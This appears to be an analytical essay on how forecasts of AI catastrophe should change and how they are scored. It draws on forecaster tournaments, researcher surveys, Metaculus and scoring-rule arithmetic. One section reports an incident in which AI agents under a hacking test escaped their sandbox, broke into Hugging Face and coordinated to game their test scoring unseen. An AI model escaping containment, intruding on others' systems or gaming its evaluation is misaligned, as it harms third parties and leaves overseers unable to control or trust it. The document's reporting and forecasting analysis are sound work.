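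Their example is a bet that two fair coins will both land heads, which starts at 25%. If the first coin lands tails, the probability drops to zero and stays there, a movement of 0.25², or 1/16. If the first lands heads, the probability rises to 50% and then goes to either 100% or zero, a total movement of 1/16 + 1/4, or 5/16. The two cases are equally likely, so the average is 3/16, which is 0.25 × 0.75. The rule holds because a rational forecaster's successive changes are uncorrelated, so their variances add up to the variance of the final answer, which is *p*(1 − *p*) for a question that ends at 0 or 1.

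For a 5% forecast of catastrophe, the expected movement is 0.05 × 0.95, or 0.0475. If no evidence arrives before the outcome is known, the forecast has a 5% chance of jumping to 100%, which adds 0.9025 to the movement, and a 95% chance of dropping to zero, which adds 0.0025. Nearly all of the expected movement then comes from the case in which the catastrophe happens.

Researchers can apply the test before any catastrophe occurs, because over any period expected movement equals the expected fall in *p*(1 − *p*) from start to end. A forecaster who goes from 5% to 20% after an alarming news story, and back to 5% a month later, has moved by 0.045 and is exactly as uncertain as before. One such episode proves little, but if she does this after every such story, she is overreacting.

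Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to forecasts that more than three thousand people made about nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. On average, the forecasts moved about 20% more than the reduction in uncertainty justified. People whose forecasts moved a lot on one event tended to show the same pattern on others, so excess movement seems to be a lasting trait. Prices for sports events on Betfair, a large betting exchange, came close to satisfying the rule once the economists had removed rapid fluctuations that looked like trading noise. An algorithm's predictions of baseball games moved slightly too little.

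The test is much better at judging groups than individuals. A rational person who starts at 50% has a small chance of moving a great deal on a single question. For rejecting her rationality with 95% confidence, the lowest cutoff that Augenblick and Rabin report proving is a movement of 2.07, though their simulations suggest that the true cutoff is closer to 1.31. She would need about 130 changes of ten percentage points each to reach even 1.31. Augenblick and Rabin also show that a single series of very small movements can never fail the test. Someone whose probability of AI catastrophe has stayed at 1% for ten years may be stubborn, or may have seen nothing that warranted a change, and we can't tell which from the series alone.

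### How often should the number change?

The same arithmetic gives a rough idea of how often a forecast about AI should change. In *You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently*, Thomas Kwa considers someone who starts at 50% and moves one point up or down at a time until she reaches 0% or 100%. Each step adds 0.0001 to her movement, and the expected total is 0.25, so she should expect about 2,500 steps. If the evidence arrives evenly over ten years, that is four or five steps a week. If she starts at 5%, she should expect 475 steps, or nearly one a week.

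A commenter named Lawrence objected that evidence need not come in small, even steps. If each step were ten points, a forecaster who starts at 50% should expect only 25 of them. He also described someone who thinks there is a 50% chance of doom, spread evenly over the next ten years, and expects no warning. Her forecast would fall by around a tenth of a point each week that passed safely. The only change of more than one point would be the catastrophe itself, so she should expect an average of only 0.5 such changes over the decade. The average can also mislead. A forecaster who starts at 1% and moves in one-point steps should expect 99 steps, but half the time she will reach zero on the first step.

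Kwa replied that the stock market also moves in bursts, with occasional very large changes, and still often moves by 1% in a week. In a joint statement, the two then agreed that some models imply a change of at least one point in most weeks and others don't, but that the model in which no evidence arrives before the end is almost never right for a sufficiently smart forecaster. They also noted that superforecasters make many small changes, and that rounding these into fewer, larger changes makes their short-range forecasts worse.

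That record comes from questions about elections, wars and treaties, where news arrives every week. Whether it carries over to AI depends on whether a catastrophe would have visible precursors. Neither man recommends trying to change a forecast every week, and both advise thinking about the problem directly instead of fixating on news articles.

### From 5% to more than 10%

Carlsmith has broken the rule himself. In a 2021 report on AI risk, he used six premises to estimate a 5% probability of catastrophe by 2070. One premise, to which he gave a 65% chance, was that somebody would develop advanced AI systems able to plan and act for themselves by that date. Since he saw little risk without such systems, his figures implied a risk of about 5/65, or 8%, once they existed.

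He soon rejected this. When he imagined facing machines that were better than people at science, strategy and persuasion, he did not expect to feel 92% sure that everything would be fine. He more than doubled his estimate of 5%, although when he held that estimate he should have put the chance of such a large increase at less than one in two. He is not sure he had received enough worrying evidence in between to justify the change.

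Carlsmith thinks distant dangers feel unreal, even to people who accept the arguments for them. A recruit may know that he will probably watch friends die and still be shocked when it happens, and a patient who has always known that she will die learns something from a scan showing that she has months to live. When Carlsmith first used the language models of 2022 and 2023, part of him was surprised, although he had expected quick progress. Similarly, a paper in which researchers put 25 AI characters in a simulated town made him more inclined to believe that we live in a simulation, although a year earlier he would have thought it very likely that he would one day see such an experiment. A forecaster who can predict that an event will frighten her, and who thinks the fear will be justified, should let that fear affect her forecast now.

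The martingale property applies only to future opinions that a forecaster expects to be rational. Someone with a fear of flying knows that his estimate of the chance of a crash will shoot up once he is on board, but he would be foolish to raise it beforehand. A forecaster therefore has to decide whether fear at close range would be insight or panic, which Carlsmith calls a judgement call. He mostly trusts his later self, who will have seen more, so he accepts that if he meets advanced AI and finds it less alarming than he expected, he should conclude that he had been too worried. That could happen, because people get used to new machines quickly.

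Carlsmith warns against using the rule to defend an old number. Suppose a sceptic who put the risk at one in five million sees worrying demonstrations and now finds 20% reasonable. By his earlier figure, this change had less than a one-in-a-million chance of happening. It is far more likely that the earlier figure was much too low. Carlsmith recommends that the sceptic say "oops" and adopt his best current estimate, rather than a lower one chosen to look consistent. He gives the same advice to pessimists who see signs of hope. A large change that the evidence doesn't explain shows that at least one of the two estimates was wrong, but not which one.

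### Should one dramatic event change a forecast?

Scott Alexander (2024), in *Against Learning From Dramatic Events*, argues that people should hardly change their forecasts after a disaster that they already knew could happen. His example is the possibility that COVID-19 escaped from a laboratory. Suppose that before the pandemic you thought the chance of a laboratory leak causing a pandemic was either 33% or 10% per decade, and you gave the two theories even odds. Your forecast for a decade would be about 21%. If COVID-19 turns out to have been a leak, the forecast rises to about 27.5%, and if it wasn't, it falls to about 20%. Anyone who would ban dangerous virus research at 27.5% should probably want to ban it at 20% too, so whether COVID-19 was a leak should make little difference to policy.

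He says the same of the attacks of 11 September 2001. Analysts could have fitted a curve to the sizes of earlier terrorist attacks, estimated that an enormous one would happen about every fifty years, and planned for as much protection as they would wish they had bought when it came. After the attack, they could have kept to the same plan. Instead, in his view, the United States was so surprised that it went to the opposite extreme and saw terrorists everywhere. This is the martingale property applied to policy, since a country that can predict how it will feel after a disaster can act on that feeling beforehand.

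However, the change in his example is small because the theories he chose differ only by a factor of about three. Take a forecaster who gives 90% to a theory on which the chance of a leak pandemic is 0.1% per decade and 10% to one on which it is 33%. Her forecast is 3.4%. A single leak pandemic should raise it to about 32%, because such an event was 330 times as probable on the second theory. Neither forecast was a mistake. How far one event should move a forecast depends on how uncertain the forecaster was about its frequency, and she is likely to be very uncertain about a kind of disaster that has never happened.

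Alexander accepts that people should change their minds a lot after an event they had thought almost impossible, or one that exposes a deeper flaw in their model. His advice is therefore most reliable for events with a long record, such as mass shootings, and least reliable for new technologies. The first serious accident of a new kind also brings an investigation, which may reveal more than the fact that the accident happened. An event can also change how often similar events happen later, for example if attackers copy a method that worked.

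He also thinks that dramatic events matter because they help people act together, as well as for the evidence they provide. People in Hollywood knew about sexual abuse there long before the allegations against the producer Harvey Weinstein. The scandal let everyone who wanted to act see that others would join them. Concern might likewise surge after an AI accident because people saw a chance to act together, so the surge alone would not show that careful forecasters had learned much from the accident.

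*Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) reports that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence, based on an experiment and data from betting and financial markets. People who follow AI news mostly see weak evidence, so if the finding applies to them, they will probably change their forecasts too much from week to week and too little when something decisive happens.

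### Two groups that tried to change each other's minds

The Forecasting Research Institute's study of a worried group and a sceptical group also tested how far argument alone could move forecasts of AI risk. In April and May 2023, the Institute brought together 22 people chosen because they disagreed. Nine of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters, and the other two were specialists in the subject. The 11 worried participants were all specialists. The organisers found them through staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and through the effective altruism movement, which had long been concerned about AI. Over eight weeks, the participants read background material, wrote forecasts and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

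A sceptical group and a worried group debated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Little of this small convergence came from the debate. Of the six worried participants who lowered their forecasts, three said they did so because politicians and the public had started paying attention to AI after the release of GPT-4. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so the remaining disagreement wasn't due to misunderstanding.

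The participants also looked for cruxes, questions that would mostly be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their forecasts for 2100. One of the strongest was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that an AI had dangerous capabilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The Forecasting Research Institute calculated that, for the median pair of participants, the answer would narrow the gap between their forecasts by about 5% on average, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

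The Institute illustrates how far one good crux might move a person on each side:

| | Forecast now | If the crux happens (20% chance) | If it doesn't (80% chance) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worried participant | 25% | 6.2% | 29.7% |
| Sceptic | 1% | 3.37% | 0.41% |

Both rows satisfy the martingale property, since the two possible forecasts average out to the present one. The rows describe different questions because what would reassure one group was seldom what would alarm the other. The worried group's best cruxes were mostly about progress in making AI systems safe, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI systems seeking power in harmful ways. Near-term economic effects and many of the commonly debated advances in capability were weak cruxes for both groups.

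The martingale property helps explain why no question could be expected to close much of the gap. Each side expects its own forecast to stay the same on average, so if both give the same probability to each answer, the expected gap can't shrink. They can expect a question to bring them closer only if they also disagree about how likely each answer is. The Institute similarly argues that if a single question could settle most of a large dispute, the two sides would probably disagree less already.

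The sceptics' median probability that AI would surpass people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 was 90%. A sceptic who held both this median and the 0.12% median for catastrophe would have to put the risk of catastrophe, given such AI, at no more than 0.12%/0.9, or about 0.13%. The arrival of such AI should therefore hardly worry that sceptic, unless it also did something unexpected. The sceptics held this view because they thought that the world usually changes slowly and that AI would take centuries to displace humans as the main force shaping the future. Their median date for that was 2450, compared with 2045 for the worried group.

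One reader of the results argued that if capable forecasters spend weeks on a complicated argument and do not change their minds, the argument is probably weaker than its supporters believe. A participant replied that the Institute had picked these forecasters for their scepticism, so the result is weaker evidence than the same result from a random sample would be. He added that the forecasters had earned their records on geopolitical questions that resolved within months. Another reader thought the definition too narrow, because most of the AI takeovers he feared would leave the economy growing and many people alive. The organisers had checked a different outcome, the death of more than 60% of humanity within five years, and the groups still gave 1% and 32%.

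Opponents who work together often converge little. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration* (2026), a survey of 29 scholars who took part in 13 such projects, found that the projects usually led to a better understanding of the problem but rarely to a clear winner. All 29 had finished their projects, so the survey leaves out collaborations that broke down.

The Forecasting Research Institute reported no resolved cruxes when it published the results, and expects most to resolve in 2030. A finding of dangerous capabilities could settle the METR question sooner, but the question can't resolve as "no" until the deadline. By then it should be clear which group better predicted the AI of 2030. The Institute leaves open how much that should count in favour of that group's forecast for 2100.

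## What probabilities have forecasters given, and how have they changed?

The Forecasting Research Institute chose the participants in its 2023 debate because they disagreed, so their forecasts were unusually far apart. In larger groups, the median probability that AI will kill a tenth of humanity by 2100 has ranged from about 2% to 12%. The table lists the main published medians, starting with those from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Institute ran in 2022. The people, the event and sometimes the deadline differ from row to row, so the medians don't form a single series.

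| Date | Group | Event | Deadline | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June–October 2022 | Superforecasters, XPT | AI kills more than 10% of humans within five years | 2100 | 2.13% |
| June–October 2022 | AI experts, XPT | AI kills more than 10% of humans within five years | 2100 | 12% |
| June–October 2022 | Superforecasters, XPT | AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | 2100 | 0.38% |
| June–October 2022 | AI experts, XPT | AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | 2100 | 3% |
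| 2022 | AI researchers, AI Impacts survey | "Extremely bad" long-run outcome, given AI that outperforms people at every task | None | 5% |
| October 2023 | AI researchers, AI Impacts survey | AI causes extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | None | 5% |
| December 2024 | AI researchers, AI Impacts survey | AI causes extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | None | 10% |
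| January 2025 | Metaculus users | Extinction from any cause | 2100 | 1% |
| October 2025 | Metaculus users | Extinction from any cause | 2100 | 1% |
| January 2025 | Metaculus users | AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | 2100 | 1% |
| October 2025 | Metaculus users | AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | 2100 | 2% |
| May–June 2026 | Superforecasters, Institute's panel | AI kills more than 10% of humans within five years | 2100 | 2.4% |
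| May–June 2026 | AI experts, Institute's panel | AI kills more than 10% of humans within five years | 2100 | 5% |

### The tournament of 2022

The XPT brought together 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, disease and other threats to human survival. They first forecast alone, then in teams of only superforecasters or only experts, then in mixed teams. In the fourth stage, each team read another team's arguments and could revise its forecasts. The Institute offered prizes for good written arguments.

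Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 in time to reward the forecaster, so for dates after 2030 the Institute used reciprocal scoring. Participants also predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would answer, and those who came closest scored highest.

In the AI results, which Rose Hadshar wrote up with the Institute, the median expert's probability of a catastrophe was almost six times the median superforecaster's, and the median expert's probability of extinction was about eight times as high. Doubts about whether advanced AI would arrive explain only part of this gap. In a follow-up survey, participants assumed that AI able to replace human labour cheaply and fully would exist by 2070. The superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' from 2% to 6%. Some of the rise may come from the wording, because the follow-up question didn't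 specify that AI had to be the cause. For extinction by 2200, the superforecasters' median tripled to 3%, while the experts' rose only to 7%.

Both groups thought extinction much less likely than the death of a tenth of humanity, possibly because of the logistics. Some team members wrote that killing everyone would be very difficult, since millions of people live in remote places that an AI would have little reason to reach. Others replied that an AI might invent weapons nobody has thought of, and that it might need to succeed only once.

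Participants who were good at predicting other people's answers, as measured by their reciprocal scores, gave lower estimates. The median probability of extinction by AI by 2100 was 0.088% among the top fifth of superforecasters on this measure and 0.24% among the top fifth of AI experts, compared with 3% among all AI experts. This would support low estimates if people who predict their colleagues well also predict the distant future well, but nobody has established this. The top fifth of AI experts was also only five people. The superforecasters scored better mainly because they were good at predicting other superforecasters, a small community whose members often discuss forecasts with one another.

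The groups' forecasts did not converge during the XPT. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, few participants changed their minds, even among the most active, although they were offered money for persuading others. In the comments, several participants blamed the format. One recalled that feedback on his arguments often took more than a week, by which time he had forgotten the details, and that his team was a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. Another wanted calls in which people could question each other's assumptions. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

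Better discussion would probably not have resolved the disagreement. The participants in the 2023 debate had video calls and far more time, and still converged very little. The XPT's organisers found that people who gave high risk estimates for AI tended to do the same for nuclear weapons and engineered diseases. Part of the disagreement may therefore be about how fragile the world is in general, which a discussion of AI would barely address. The most and least worried participants also largely agreed on 45 shorter-range questions, so few events in the next several years were likely to prove either side wrong.

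### From 2022 to 2026

The Institute's standing panel answered almost the same question about the death of a tenth of humanity between 19 May and 10 June 2026. Insider.gr, a Greek site that carried a Bloomberg article on the results, gives medians that can stand beside those of the XPT:

| Deadline | Superforecasters, 2022 | Superforecasters, 2026 | AI experts, 2022 | AI experts, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
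| 2030 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.35% | 0.3% |
| 2050 | 0.73% | 0.88% | 5% | 2% |
| 2100 | 2.13% | 2.4% | 12% | 5% |

The experts' median for 2100 fell by more than half, but AI experts may not have become less worried, because the 2026 panel consists of different experts and that alone could account for the whole fall. The XPT had only about 30 AI experts. Among its experts on all subjects, 42% had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

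The superforecasters' figures for 2050 and 2100 hardly moved, while their figure for 2030 rose tenfold, from 0.01% to 0.1%. The implied annual risk rose even more, by a factor of about eighteen, because the time left until the end of 2030 shrank from just over eight years to about four and a half between the two surveys. At a constant annual risk, the forecast would have dropped to about 0.006%. If the two groups of superforecasters are comparable, they seem to expect that any catastrophe would come sooner, without thinking it much more likely over the century. I would not put much weight on this, though, because both 2030 figures are close to zero, and a person who thinks "almost certainly not" may choose between them fairly arbitrarily.

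The panel also forecast under different assumptions about AI progress. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, and in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert's probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 was 2% with slow progress and 10% with rapid progress. For 2030, the figures were 0.08% and 1%. These forecasts will help in interpreting later surveys, because an expert who goes from 5% to 10% after progress proves rapid may not have changed her mind about how dangerous such AI is.

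### Surveys of AI researchers

The research group AI Impacts surveyed people who publish in leading AI venues in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to its *FAQ*. Each survey drew a new sample, so the results can show a change in the field's views but not in any particular researcher's. The 2022 survey had about 700 respondents from two venues, and the 2023 survey had 2,778 from six, AI Impacts reports.

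The best comparison is between 2023 and 2024, when researchers answered the same question about the probability of AI "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In 2023, the median was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, from 1,321 answers, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). In 2024, the median was 10% and the mean was 18.3%, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), from the Hungarian business site Portfolio.

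The median doubled from 5% to 10%, while the mean rose by only about an eighth. One likely reason is that most people answer in round numbers. Across the three versions of the extinction question in the 2024 survey, 51% of researchers gave at least 10%. If only a few percent had answered 5% instead, the median would have been 5%. So a small shift in opinion, or a slightly different sample, could have produced the doubling. Wording matters about as much. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) found that between 38% and 51% of respondents in 2023 gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction, depending on the question.

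The median also doesn't show how widely researchers disagree. A quarter of the 2024 respondents gave 1% or less and a quarter gave 25% or more, according to figures that the commentator Richard Hanania cites as evidence that the field can't agree on anything.

Researchers' expectations about when AI will outperform people have changed more clearly. In the first survey, they gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2061. That date moved to 2059 in the 2022 survey, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. The largest change came between 2022 and 2023, when the median probability of the worst outcomes stayed at 5%, although on differently worded questions. Answers to a question without a deadline need not change with expectations about timing, since someone may think a danger will come earlier without thinking it more likely. The dates also depend on wording.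 When researchers in the 2024 survey were asked instead about the automation of every occupation, their median date was 2098, and the survey's organisers could not fully explain the 56-year difference.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* argues that the way the survey asks about extinction promotes the idea that AI threatens human survival. That concern fits the results of a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, which Portfolio describes. Only 3% named existential risk as their main worry in an open-ended question. But the two surveys' results are compatible, since a person can give extinction a 10% chance and still worry more about disinformation.

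About one in ten of the 19,874 researchers invited in 2024 replied, and the organisers think the sample probably included too few people from the leading AI companies. The choice of respondents can make a large difference. Before an event at Harvard University, the audience answered a slightly altered version of the same question, and their mean was 50.5%, about three times the researchers' mean. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes this partly to people having chosen to attend, and also mentions the altered wording, the answer format and the two years of AI progress between the surveys.

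### Metaculus

People can revise their forecasts on the forecasting platform Metaculus at any time, so its questions could in principle show a change within days. Its question *Will humans go extinct before 2100?* (jzima, 2017) covers extinction from any cause. In January 2025, the question had 1,285 forecasters and stood at 1%, with a range of 0.1% to 8%. It was still at 1% in October 2025.

The forecast on a narrower Metaculus question, *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000*, did rise, from 1% in January 2025 to 2% in October. But the number of forecasters also grew, from 44 to 76, so the newcomers alone could account for the increase. In January the mean was 19.1%, which implies that some of the 44 had given very high figures.

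By October, Metaculus users gave a 2% chance that AI would reduce humanity to fewer than 5,000 people, but only a 1% chance that humans would go extinct from any cause. Both estimates could be right if a few thousand people were likely to survive until 2100, but more probably the two questions attracted different forecasters. *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?* (will_aldred, 2024), a related question, also stood at 2%, with 142 forecasters.

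Platforms and panels differ more on less extreme disasters. Metaculus users gave a 33% chance that the world's population would fall by at least 10% within some five-year period before 2100. In the XPT, the median forecast for a catastrophe of about that size, again from any cause, was 9% among superforecasters and 20% among experts.

### Percentages and odds

People's estimates also depend on the answer format. In the XPT report's survey of the public, estimates of extinction were about six orders of magnitude lower when people had to give odds of one in some number than when they had to give a percentage, according to a reader who discussed the result under the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement. That is the difference between 5% and 1 in 20 million. No real difference of opinion can explain it, so at least one of the formats failed to capture what people believed.

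The reader who raised the result suggested that asking for a percentage draws people towards numbers between 1 and 99. People usually see percentages used for elections and odds of one in a million used for lotteries. Another commenter suspected that the very improbable events offered as examples had affected people's answers more than the odds format did. To separate the two effects, he proposed having one group answer in percentages after seeing rare events, such as being killed by lightning, and another answer in odds after seeing common ones, such as rolling a five.

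An employee of the Institute, speaking for himself, expected the effect to be weaker among the XPT's participants, because most of the experts had already formed careful opinions and superforecasters are used to probabilities. The reader replied that an effect a thousand times weaker would still change their estimates by a factor of a thousand.

The superforecasters did not limit themselves to whole percentages. Their median probability of extinction by AI by 2030 was 0.0001%, or one in a million. I worry more about the surveys of AI researchers, most of whom have had no training in forecasting. If the format pushed up their answers, the 10% median is too high, but comparing surveys from two years could still be sound if both used the same format.

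### After the break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of its AI agents when the agents escaped from an isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The researchers running the test did not know this was happening. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research investigated at OpenAI's invitation. According to *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, on the Czech site SMARTmania, they found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that roughly 700 had joined the attack, mainly to find out how the test was scoring them and to game the scoring. Other developers soon disclosed similar incidents.

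The incident could reasonably have raised or lowered a forecast. Many people would take it as a sign that developers can't control their systems. But some members of the Institute's panel had given low estimates in the spring because they expected warning events to bring protective rules before a tenth of humanity could die. For them, a frightening incident that killed nobody might be reassuring if governments then acted.

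No known series of comparable probabilities spans the incidents. The Institute's panel had finished answering a month earlier, and it planned to devote its next survey to the benefits of AI. The Metaculus figures above are older still. AI Impacts published its latest results in September 2026, during the public alarm, but the researchers had answered in December 2024, so their 10% median can't be a reaction to anything that happened in 2026.

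Two surveys followed the incidents, but neither asked for a probability. The firm Public First polled more than two thousand people in each of six Western countries for Politico on 13–15 September. Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* reports that, on average, 12% agreed that AI will almost certainly destroy humanity, while 22% to 33%, depending on the country, saw a very low risk or none. In early October, the publication Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers how plausible it was that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 30.4% found it very plausible and 7.8% not plausible at all. Neither survey had an earlier round, so it is unclear whether these shares had risen.

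### Statements by individuals

The estimates that received most attention after the incidents came from individuals. On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced his resignation and wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He gave no probability, but Evan Hubinger, responding to him, gave a figure of more than 10% within the next decade, which some reports credited to Coxon. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) quotes Hubinger correctly, but the summary at the top attributes the figure to Anthropic's safety researchers in general and shortens the deadline to "this decade". According to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*, Hubinger also said the risk from present models is low, so his estimate concerns systems that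 do not exist yet.

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work that underlies modern AI, has given two estimates that aren't directly comparable. In August he told CNN that his p(doom) was between 10% and 20%. In September he told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade "doesn't seem an unreasonable estimate", as International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reports. The second statement concerns extinction within ten years, while p(doom) usually has no deadline and may include outcomes other than extinction, so the two figures don't show that his estimate fell. Hinton also said in August that anyone who gives such a probability "is really just making a wild guess", according to Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*.

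The same article includes a chart in which experts give dangerous AI capabilities a 21.5% chance of causing catastrophic harm between 2025 and 2030. According to *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the 272 experts rated severity in ten areas of harm, including financial loss and privacy, so this figure isn't a probability of extinction either.

Other estimates are higher, but their conditions differ. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports that Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the risk of extinction at about 50% without naming a date, and that Marcus Williams of OpenAI gave 70% within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Irving's remark comes from interviews by the nonprofit Palisade Research, in which Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gave at least 10%. Palisade acknowledges that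 it approached people through its own contacts, that people with something to say were more likely to agree to an interview, and that members of safety teams are over-represented.

A few people have described a change in their own views. The AI researcher Paul Christiano said in September that he now saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", but he gave no number (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) writes that until recently he worried more about climate change than about AI. In January 2025, his main argument against the danger was that an AI would have to want things before it could want to kill anyone. He now regards his old arguments as the kind that come to mind first and have well-known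 replies.

Gowers had begun to reconsider after a colleague invited him to advise a new AI safety institute. He learned the more disturbing details of the Hugging Face attack only later, around the time he read *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book arguing that superhuman AI built with current methods would kill everyone. Even he probably couldn't say how much the attack alone had changed his mind.

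## Can forecasts of a catastrophe be scored?

The usual way to decide which of these estimates to believe is to compare the forecasters' records. A scoring rule gives each forecast a penalty once the outcome is known, and the forecaster with the lowest average penalty has done best. AI catastrophe has no outcomes to score yet, and nobody would be left to score forecasts after extinction. Researchers have instead scored the same forecasters on nearer-term questions, tried to infer beliefs from bets and interest rates, and scored forecasters on how well they predict one another's forecasts.

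### A 1% forecast against a 0.1% forecast

The Brier score is (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the stated probability and *y* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The logarithmic score, written so that lower is better, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Both rules are proper, meaning that a forecaster gets her best expected score by stating the probability she believes.

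| Forecast | Brier, no event | Brier, event | Logarithmic, no event | Logarithmic, event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0001 | 0.980 | 0.010 | 4.6 |
| 0.1% | 0.000001 | 0.998 | 0.001 | 6.9 |
| 0% | 0 | 1 | 0 | infinite |

If no catastrophe happens, a forecaster who said 0.1% beats one who said 1%, but only by about 0.0001 on the Brier score and 0.009 on the logarithmic score. If one happens, she loses by 0.018 and 2.3 respectively. She would need about 180 non-events to make up for one event on the Brier score, and about 250 on the logarithmic score. Each non-event has a likelihood ratio of only 0.999/0.99, or 1.009, in favour of her figure, so even a hundred independent non-events would favour it by a factor of only about 2.5.

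The Brier score barely separates the two forecasters even after the event, and someone who had called the event impossible would do only 2% worse than the one who said 1%. The logarithmic score separates them clearly, but it is sensitive to mistakes in recording what happened. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) shows that if some answers are recorded wrongly, forecasters can improve their logarithmic scores by avoiding extreme probabilities, even when they believe the extreme ones are right. The paper cites error rates of 1–5% for questions resolved with an AI search tool. With an error rate of 1%, events that happen one time in a thousand would be recorded as happening about eleven times in a thousand.

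Averaging over many questions doesn't help much, because rare events contribute little to the average. A forecaster who always states the correct base rate *b* has an expected Brier score of *b*(1 − *b*), which is 0.25 for a coin flip and 0.0475 for a 5% event. Paleka and colleagues imagine a test with fifty questions of each kind. One forecaster predicts every rare event perfectly but can only state the base rate for the coin flips, so she averages 0.125. Another can only state the base rate for the rare events but does somewhat better than chance on the coin flips, and averages about 0.1. The second gets the better score, although anyone worried about catastrophes would rather have the first.

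Contests that reward only the winner make this worse. Paleka and colleagues quote the winner of a 2022 contest, who said he had chosen his answers to maximise his chance of winning, not the accuracy of each one. Suppose a contest includes twenty independent risks of 1% each. A contestant who calls them all impossible will beat an honest one on those questions 82% of the time.

### How many events would it take?

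If each of *n* independent events has a 1% chance of happening, the chance that none happens is 0.99ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, we need 0.99ⁿ to be no more than 0.05:

*n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1*

So it takes 299 events. For a probability of 0.1% it takes about 3,000, and in general roughly three divided by the probability.

One event would still not show that 1% was right. The chance of exactly one event in 300 is 15% if the true probability is 1%, and 22% if it is 0.1%, so that result would slightly favour the lower figure.

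Forecasts of AI catastrophe can't be tested against 300 independent events. Asking about each of the next 300 years would not provide them, because the same unknown facts about AI affect the answer for every year. Paleka and colleagues describe a similar problem with political questions that all depend on one election. A forecaster who guesses the election correctly appears highly skilled across the whole set.

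A good general record is little evidence that a forecaster's lowest probabilities are accurate. Suppose a superforecaster has answered hundreds of questions and gave a probability of 0.01% on fifty of them. If events of that kind happen 1% of the time, she is wrong by a factor of a hundred, yet there is a 60% chance that none of the fifty has happened and her record looks flawless. Her calibration on events she called 20% or 70% likely is good evidence of general competence, but it can't reveal this error.

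A forecaster can also be well calibrated while knowing very little. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a conclave in which one of 100 cardinals will become pope. Someone who gives each cardinal 1% is perfectly calibrated without knowing anything about any of them. A better-informed observer gives 10% to each of five favourites, including the eventual pope, and 0.5% to each of the rest. Her calibration is worse, because one in five of her 10% forecasts came true and none of her 0.5% forecasts did, but her Brier score is better, at about 0.0085 against 0.0099. A group that assigned every proposed danger the same tiny base rate could likewise look well calibrated without being able to tell which danger was the serious one.

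### The first results from the XPT

The XPT's organisers had hoped to get round this problem by checking whether people who were accurate on short-range questions held different views about long-range risks. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved, and in September 2025 the organisers published the results. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned in 2022 to four AI outcomes that then occurred:

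| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a multiple-choice test in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

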